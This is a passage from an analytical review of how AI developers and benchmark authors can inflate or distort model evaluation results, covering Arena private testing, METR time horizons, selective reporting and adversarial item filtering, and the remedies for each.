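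- The extra training that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.

It also assumes that each additional unit of training costs at least as much as the last.

Chen and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium in the developers' choices of training. They prove that there is at most one. In it, nobody does any benchmark-specific training and the models rank by capability. It exists only if overtaking never pays, which means that for every place $r$ below the top

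$$c(e_r) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r$$

Here $e_r$ is the least training that would move the model in place $r$ past the one above it when nobody else trains.

Suppose first place is worth $10 million more than second, and the second-place developer could take the lead by spending $1 million on training. If nobody else is training, it gains $9 million by doing so. The first-place developer then has a reason to spend slightly more, and the second to respond. Eventually one of them stops because the contest is too expensive. The other can then cut back too, which makes overtaking cheap again, so no combination of budgets is stable.

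The risk is greatest when models have similar scores, as they often do on benchmarks that are nearly solved or extremely hard. It also depends on how places are rewarded. Developers near the top have the most incentive to overtake each other if only first place is rewarded, while moving up a place is worth less if the reward falls gradually down the ranking.

#### Training every model before the test

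The benchmark's designer can make it harder for developers to raise a model's rank by giving every model the same benchmark-specific training before testing it, a method called *tune-before-test*. This training gives every model the easy gains, so a developer who wants to move up has to find improvements that are harder to make.

Chen and colleagues tested their assumptions on five sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, using size as a stand-in for capability. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, 18 additional training steps would have been enough to change the ranking. After all the models had received the same 3,000 steps of training, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668 additional steps.

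The second figure, 384,668, is an extrapolation from curves fitted to at most 3,000 steps of training, less than a hundredth of the way to the predicted overtaking point. The experiment supports the claim that overtaking becomes much harder, but not such an exact figure. The five models also come from one developer and differ mainly in size. Rival companies' models differ in their strengths and earlier training, so a weaker model might learn a particular test faster than a stronger one, which would violate the third assumption.

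Tune-before-test also requires the evaluator to pay for the training and to have enough access to each model to carry it out, which companies that offer their models only online may not allow. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes it harder to distinguish what a model can already do from how well it adapts during the evaluation. Someone who plans to use a model without further training may care more about the untuned score.

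### Similar models or specialists

In the game above, developers choose only how much to train for the benchmark. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, let them divide their investment among several skills. Each developer wants to maximise its average chance of beating its rivals, weighted by skill, minus the cost of the investment. If $\theta_{i,k}$ is developer $i$'s level in skill $k$ and $w_k$ is the skill's weight, the return to raising that level is

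$$\frac{w_k}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\sigma'(\theta_{i,k}-\theta_{j,k})$$

where $N$ is the number of developers and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the curve that turns a difference in level into a chance of winning. The slope is steepest when two models are equal. On the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, a point gained against a rival 200 points away is worth about 73% as much as a point against an equal rival. At a distance of 400 points, it is worth only 33% as much. A developer who is far behind in a skill therefore gains little per point, but may still invest in it if points are cheap there.

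Raman and colleagues prove that if all developers are equally good at turning investment into each skill, they can end up building models with identical profiles, provided returns to investment diminish quickly enough for the competition to settle. Developers with different advantages can specialise. In one example, each of two developers is four times as productive in one skill as in the other, and each invests only in its stronger skill. But in another, two developers with very different production methods build models with nearly identical profiles, partly because both face the same skill weights.

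To see what happens in practice, they used LM Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 for eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. On LM Arena, people compare answers from two models. After removing differences in overall strength and in category difficulty, they found that developers' profiles were hardly more alike than randomly shuffled ones. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were consistently strong in creative writing relative to their overall level. Some of this persistence is expected because the same model can remain a developer's best for several quarters.

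Developers also improved more where they were further behind. Across 106 occasions when one of 12 developers changed its top model, being 10 points further behind the best rival was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Raman and colleagues corrected for noise in the ratings, which made little difference. The true relationship may still be weaker, because the analysis compares each developer's gaps with its own average gap in the same category. With only about nine releases per developer, an unusually large gap will tend to precede an above-average gain even if the developer isn't deliberately catching up.

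Overall performance converged as well. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the 50th by 66%. Developers became closer in overall performance without becoming interchangeable, which fits the theory. But Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused the change. Weaker developers could also have caught up because training methods spread or because customers complained about the same faults.

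### Can a developer game METR's time horizon?

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons between 1 and 4 hours, and that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Published descriptions show that many tasks of about this length are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering problems. A developer could commission similar tasks and train on them to raise its models' measured horizons. The post doesn't accuse any company of doing so on purpose. Developers already train for this kind of work for other reasons, so horizons could rise without anyone intending it.

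The range from 1 to 4 hours covers two doublings, so 14 tasks amount to seven per doubling. If tasks are about equally common on either side of the model's horizon, all have the same weight, and the slope of METR's curve stays fixed, moving the curve one doubling to the right raises the predicted number of successes by seven. One additional success therefore raises the horizon by a seventh of a doubling, or about 10%. At METR's original trend of a doubling every seven months, that increase equals a month of progress.

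A few tasks do matter a lot, but they span a wider range of lengths than the alleged 1 to 4 hours. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a two-hour horizon has a predicted success rate between 25% and 75% on tasks from about 20 minutes to 12 hours. If the slope is fixed, the Rasch argument also applies, so turning a failure into a success raises the horizon by the same amount whatever the task's length. A developer could then gain just as much by improving the model on shorter tasks it still fails. When each model has its own slope, as in METR's method, successes on long tasks tend to count for more.

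METR's staff have responded to parts of the criticism. Speaking personally, one said in reply to the post that other curves produce the same exponential trend, so the trend doesn't come from choosing a logistic curve. One of the original study's authors agreed that the limited number and range of tasks is one of the main reasons people read too much into time horizons.

That author's later article for METR, published in January 2026, says that developers can use anything with automatic grading as a training environment, and it doesn't claim that the suite is safe from this. To fully avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would need tasks more realistic than the developers' own training environments, which is hard. The article also says that the original suite had too few tasks over two hours, a problem that the larger suite reduced later that month.

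The article's main defence is that the long-run trend matters more than any single model's horizon, and that there is little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. This is a good answer to the worry about 14 tasks, because a few extra successes can't produce a rise from seconds to hours over several years.

It works less well against training for the type of test. If every developer trains heavily on automatically graded software problems, horizons can rise across the whole suite and for every new model, which would change the trend. Evaluators couldn't detect this with private tasks of the same kind, because the models would do better on those too. They would have to test the models on work that is hard to grade automatically.

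## What each rule rewards in those who build or choose suites

A developer can also raise its reported benchmark results without changing the model, by choosing which benchmarks to report and sometimes which items to leave out. Benchmark authors choose items too, but they usually want a test that stays difficult, because researchers lose interest in one that every model passes. An evaluator who answers to a regulator or the public worries instead that a model will pass the test and then cause harm.

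Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 items. The model's developer could report 100% by deleting the 20 items it failed. The test's author could instead delete 60 of the solved items, report 50%, and call the test unsolved. Either could describe the deletions as quality control, and could be right if the deleted items were faulty.

### The profitable move under each rule

The table lists, under each rule, the change to a suite that most helps a developer. "Derived" marks a change that follows from the arithmetic alone.

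| Rule | Profitable move | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Total of successes | Add items, even ones the model rarely solves | Partly documented: companies have announced solved problems without the number attempted |
| Average | Delete failures or add easy items | Partly documented: developers have left items out, for stated technical reasons |
| Failure count | Test fewer items | Derived |
| Failure rate | Add items the model never fails | Derived |
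| Item-weighted average | Copy or enlarge favourable groups | Derived |
| Group-weighted average | Split favourable groups and merge unfavourable ones | Derived |
| Lowest group score | Drop the weakest group | Derived |
| Mean win rate | Choose which rivals to include | Partly documented: researchers tested the effect of extra models on a leaderboard built from votes |
| Fitted ability scale | Add items from the model's best subjects | Derived |
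| Any rule | Run many tests or model versions and publish the best | Documented |

Even when a practice is documented, the motive for it usually isn't. For example, OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It attributed the omission of the other 23 to its infrastructure, and nothing shows that it left them out to improve its score.

When a suite is scored by its average, deleting items a model fails and adding items it solves raise the score by different amounts. For a model with average $m$ on $n$ items, deleting a failure raises the average by $m/(n-1)$, while adding a solved item raises it by $(1-m)/(n+1)$. In a long suite, deleting a failure therefore raises the average about $m/(1-m)$ times as much as adding a solved item. If a model solves 80 of 100 items, a developer can raise its score to at least 90% by deleting 12 failures or by adding 100 items it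 solves. For a model that solves only 20%, adding a solved item raises the average more than deleting a failure.

Deleting items that every model fails doesn't change anyone's rank. A developer who wants to overtake a rival has to delete items that only the rival solves. If the rival leads by 80 to 78, three deletions are enough, because they leave the rival with 77. Such a small edit barely changes the averages, so readers are unlikely to notice it.

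The easiest ways to improve a safety test result involve changing the number of prompts. A developer can lower the expected failure count by using fewer prompts, or lower the failure rate by adding prompts that the model handles safely.

An evaluator may have the opposite incentive, because one who would be blamed for missing a danger benefits from a longer test, which is more likely to catch rare failures. But an evaluator who depends on the developer for access or fees may prefer a short test.

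Suppose a model scores 90% in coding and 60% in mathematics, with 100 items in each group, for an average of 75%. Adding a copy of the coding items raises the item-weighted average to 80%. Listing coding as two groups raises the group-weighted average to 80% without adding any items. A clone-invariant rule protects against exact copies, but a developer could instead add a second coding test that is similar to the first.

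### Reporting only the best results

Suppose a developer runs its model on ten suites, and the results vary around the model's true level with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5 points. If the variation is independent and follows a normal distribution, publishing the best $k$ results exaggerates the model's level by an average of

$$\frac{\sigma}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\bigl[z_{(i)}\bigr]$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. The three largest average 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66, so the best three results are 5.3 points too high.

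| Results published | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|
| All 10 | 0 |
| Best 5 | 3.7 points |
| Best 3 | 5.3 points |
| Best 1 | 7.7 points |

Running more suites makes the problem worse. The average of the best three results out of 20 would be 7.3 points too high. Developers can also choose the suites on which their model leads a particular rival by the most. If the rival is equally good and its results vary independently by the same amount, the three largest leads out of ten would average 7.5 points.

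What the extra 5.3 points mean depends on why the results vary. If the variation is luck, the advantage should disappear when somebody tests the model on new items from the same three suites. If the model is better at those three subjects, the advantage will remain, and the only mistake is to treat the scores as a measure of general ability.

*GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication by model providers as common, citing other studies, but doesn't measure how often it happens. Developers can also select among versions of a model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If a developer has four versions whose scores on each benchmark vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, picking the best version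 for each benchmark adds about 3.1 points to each score on average, and the resulting table doesn't describe any single version.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed evidence of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, the vote-based leaderboard later called LMArena and now Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of the leaderboard's comparisons between two models' answers, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

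"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some developers could test many unreleased versions in private and publish the score of only one. It identifies 27 versions that Meta tested in March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 that Meta tested on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks. It also identifies 10 from Google between January and March. It found no private versions from academic laboratories.

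Singh and colleagues simulated how much testing more versions raises the best score, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because the expected gain is proportional to that spread.

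Singh and colleagues' experiment on the real leaderboard is more useful. They submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers describe the second pair of scores as the extremes of what the two versions obtained, so the gap may exaggerate the usual difference.

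Arena replied, correctly, that the uncertainty intervals of the identical copies overlap. With margins of about 21 points on each score, a gap of 17 points could easily be luck. But a developer can exploit that luck by submitting a model repeatedly and publishing the best score. If the margins are 95% intervals, publishing the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 22.

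Versions of a model usually differ in quality as well. If their true scores have a standard deviation $\tau$ and the measurement error has a standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ observed scores exceeds the average by about

$$k_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $k_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws (1.54 for ten versions). A share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of this gain is real and the rest is luck. With ten versions and both standard deviations at 10 points, the winner looks 22 points better than average but is really only 11 points better.

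Arena's main defence concerns the part of the gain that is due to luck, which it estimates at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and expects to fade as people cast new votes after the release. With only 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, this part would be about 19 points by the usual square-root rule. If the old votes stay in the calculation, 2,000 new votes would only reduce an 11-point bias to 6.6 points.

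New votes don't remove the part of the gain that comes from real differences between versions. Arena considers it a benefit that developers can find their best model this way. That is reasonable if every developer has the same opportunity. Arena maintains that they do, because a policy it published in March 2024 lets any provider submit as many versions as capacity allows. But the version that wins votes isn't necessarily the best for other work or the one the public gets. Before the study, Meta had entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for human preferences. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena released over 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the leaderboard.

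Private testing also gives developers data. When Cohere went from one version on the leaderboard to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items with a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show that scores from human votes would rise as much.

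#### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every result, including those of private versions | Arena shares private results only with the developer, who can also withdraw a version during testing |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers may test multiple versions, with no stated number |
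| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Show models to voters at fair rates | Usually equal rates for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The last change addresses a finding that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the official list of retired models had only 47.

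LMArena (2025) marked scores from private testing as preliminary until enough people had voted on the model after its release. For models that join the leaderboard before their public release, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical. These rules deal with lucky scores and customised models. They don't prevent a developer with 27 versions from publishing the one voters like best, and outsiders still can't see how many versions the developer tried.

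### Influence over what a benchmark measures

A developer can gain even more by influencing a benchmark before anyone runs it. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and according to *The Benchmark Trap*, the company and the benchmark's makers agreed to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This arrangement shows a conflict of interest, but not that OpenAI influenced the choice of problems.

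Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the incentive with a simple model. If firm $i$ puts effort $\ell_i$ into influencing a benchmark, the weight of item $j$ becomes

$$\omega_j = \omega_j^0 + \lambda\,\ell_i\,a_{ij}$$

Here $\omega_j^0$ is the item's original weight, $\lambda$ measures how open the design process is to influence, and $a_{ij}$ indicates whether the item suits the firm's strengths. The firm receives a reward for its score and pays for influence and model development. Esposito and Zhang conclude that influence becomes more attractive as more depends on the score and as the design process becomes easier to influence. Choosing items is a special case in which each weight is zero or one. They think this form of influence is more common in practice because it can be done without adjusting numerical weights.

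The argument has a gap. In their equations, the weights affect how precisely a score measures quality but don't directly affect its level, so they assume that extra weight on a favourable item raises the firm's score. A weighted average supplies the missing step. If the weights add up to 1 and the firm's result is $R$, adding $\delta$ to the weight of an item on which it scores $s$, then rescaling the weights, changes the result by

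$$\frac{\delta\,(s-R)}{1+\delta}$$

With a result of 0.70, an item score of 0.90 and an extra weight of 0.10, the firm gains 1.8 percentage points. The conclusion therefore holds for averages, provided that the firm does better on the favoured items than on the rest of the suite, but it remains theoretical. Esposito and Zhang's data on experts' wages support their claim that difficult items are expensive to write, but don't measure influence over benchmarks.

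*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates an evaluator that sells access. Developers pay for each submission, up to ten per round, and can buy early information about how a benchmark will weight different skills. In two runs with language models playing the companies, the average gap between published scores and user satisfaction grew by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The market became slightly less concentrated in those runs, but slightly more concentrated in 30 runs where the companies followed fixed rules. Neither effect on concentration is well established, and a simulation can show only which assumptions such effects depend on, not their size in the real market.

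### Keeping the items that models fail

A benchmark author who wants a difficult test can run current models on every candidate item and keep only the items they get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, used this method. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) lists the models used to screen contributors' questions: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess.

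These models therefore score low partly because of the selection. The benchmark's makers explain that the models still score above zero because their answers vary between attempts and they can guess on multiple-choice questions. A score near zero at launch is weak evidence of how often the models fail at expert questions in general.

The filter also makes comparisons with other models unfair. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 candidate items, including 45 that both solve. If the author keeps only the 40 items that A fails, A scores zero and B scores 37.5%, because B solves 15 of those 40. Yet the two models scored the same on the full set. A later model could look like a large advance over A for the same reason.

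*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined how filtering affects tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Filtering with a stronger model lowered every model's score. With the strongest filters, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on two of the tests, so a few items could change a model's rank. The filtered tests could also be unfairly hard for models built on the same base model as the filter.

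Using models to build a test can bias it in their favour too. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared 15 models from the families used to build it with three unrelated ones. Two of the families scored higher than the unrelated models, but both already had a reputation for safety. With only three unrelated models, the study can't rule out an advantage from the filter.

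Keeping only the items that a model fails also raises the share of items with wrong answer keys, because models usually fail those items. Suppose 5 of 100 candidate items have wrong keys, and a model fails all 5 and solves 80% of the other 95. The filter removes the 76 items the model solved and keeps the other 19 sound items along with the 5 faulty ones, so the share of faulty items rises from 5% to 21%.

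This may help to explain the errors in Humanity's Last Exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) tested eight models on the original and a corrected version, and average accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points overall and by 30 to 40 points on items with a faulty question or answer. If scores on the remaining items hardly changed, roughly a quarter of the items had such errors. The comparison can't show how many of these errors are due to the filter, since that would require the error rate before filtering.

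The author's goal of a lasting test also conflicts with the evaluator's need to compare today's models. An item that every model fails doesn't help compare them, though it may become useful in a year or two. A sensible compromise would be to include a random sample of the unfiltered items and report the scores on it separately. Evaluators could then use that sample to compare all models, including those used to filter the items, and use the hard items to follow later progress.

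### Which remedies work

Each remedy works against particular moves and leaves others open.

| Remedy | Moves it prevents or exposes | Moves it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the suite in advance | Pruning and padding after the results are known | Choosing a suite that already suits the model |
| Publishing denominators and exclusions | Pruning, unreported attempts, short safety tests | Leaving out whole suites, unless the list covers every suite run |
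| Running the same models on both versions | Gains that come from a revision | A biased original version |
| Publishing item-level results | Pruning, copying and selective weights | Biased selection of the original items |
| Reporting results by group | Dilution across groups and changes in group weights | Dilution within a group |
| Independent selection | Most moves by the developer | The selector's own interests |

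Fixing the suite in advance is weak protection if the developer has already run the tests internally. In the example with ten suites, a developer that chooses three without knowing the results gains nothing on average. If its internal results have a correlation of 0.8 with the official ones, choosing by the internal results still adds 4.3 of the original 5.3 points. It would be safer for an evaluator to draw items at random from a larger pool after the developer has submitted its final model. But this makes an early design mistake harder to correct, so the rules should also specify in advance how the evaluator will handle faulty items.

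Publishing denominators and exclusions takes little work. For example, *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, used 222 questions for its main comparison and then recalculated the scores on the 187 that all 17 models had answered. No score changed by more than 1.3 points, and the top eight models kept their places. The paper also acknowledges that, under this method, a model loses credit for a good answer whenever another model leaves the same question blank.

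*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers who adapt a benchmark document the changes and report results on both versions where feasible. Running both versions takes more work than publishing a record of changes, and may be impossible for models that are no longer available. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, for example, records that on 12 October 2026 Arena changed how it detects and scores agents' failed commands. Readers can learn from such a record that old and new scores may not be comparable, but they need results for the same models on both versions to see the size of the difference.

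When results are reported by group, readers can spot a large set of easy safety prompts or a coding test that counts twice. But small groups have wide margins of error. If a suite has ten groups of 50 items and a model's true pass rate is 50% in each, its best group score will be about 11 points too high on average, by luck alone. A developer who advertises only that group is again reporting selectively. Evaluators can limit this by choosing the headline groups before the test.

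#### The cost of exposing items

Publishing test items lets outsiders check them for errors and bias, but the items can end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured how much four models depended on leaked items by giving no credit for those items but still counting them in the denominator. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average over 20 benchmark entries fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to last. Hy3-preview-Base lost only 1.31 points and took the lead with 78.55.

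This adjustment is harsh because the model might have solved some leaked items anyway. Deleting the leaked items would be more lenient. If all the entries were one pooled suite and each model had answered its leaked items correctly, ERNIE would score 82.2% on the rest and still lead, with the others between 77.6% and 79.6%. Calculating exact figures would require the results for each benchmark, but the example shows that a correction for leaks also depends on the choice of denominator.

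Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live items secret while publishing how the benchmark's makers choose items, select experts, test for leaks and retire old questions. In their model, a benchmark's validity $B$ loses a share $d$ each period and gains $A$ from new items, so it settles at $B = A/d$. If exposure raises $d$ from 20% to 50% and $A$ stays the same, long-run validity falls by 60%. The equation doesn't show how much exposure raises $d$ in practice. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty items.

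A useful compromise is to publish the score matrix with a fixed anonymous label in place of each item's text. Readers still can't check whether an answer key is correct, so an independent reviewer needs access to the text. Retired items can be published in full.

Keeping a benchmark private can also hide a change in what it rewards. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates a switch from public benchmarks to private ones that weight skills somewhat differently. When language models acted as planners, the gap between scores and user satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks but grew on the other three. One of those three was a clinical test meant mainly to measure knowledge. Its private version gave more credit for reasoning, and the simulated developers were stronger at reasoning, so scores rose although users were no better served.

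This consistent pattern disappeared when private scoring used the same weights as public scoring. It came from the difference in weights, which the researchers built into the simulation, not from secrecy. They didn't test whether any real private benchmark has this problem. An evaluator could check by taking models that can't have seen either the public or private items, running them on both sets, and comparing the results by skill.

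#### Who selects the evaluator

Independent selection counters more of the developer's tactics than any other remedy, but it requires money, expertise and access to the models. The evaluator's funding also matters. Arena, which announced in January 2026 that it had raised $150 million from investors, depends on developers' participation and so has a reason to keep them satisfied, though this doesn't show that its rankings favour anyone. Public funding would reduce this dependence, but a public evaluator may still need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

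Independent evaluators also provide little protection if a developer can see their results before choosing which to publish. Suppose a developer commissions five evaluations whose results vary by 5 points around the model's true level. Publishing only the best result overstates that level by 5.8 points on average, even if all five evaluators are honest. A regulator that relies on outside evaluations should therefore require developers to register each one before it starts and to submit every result.
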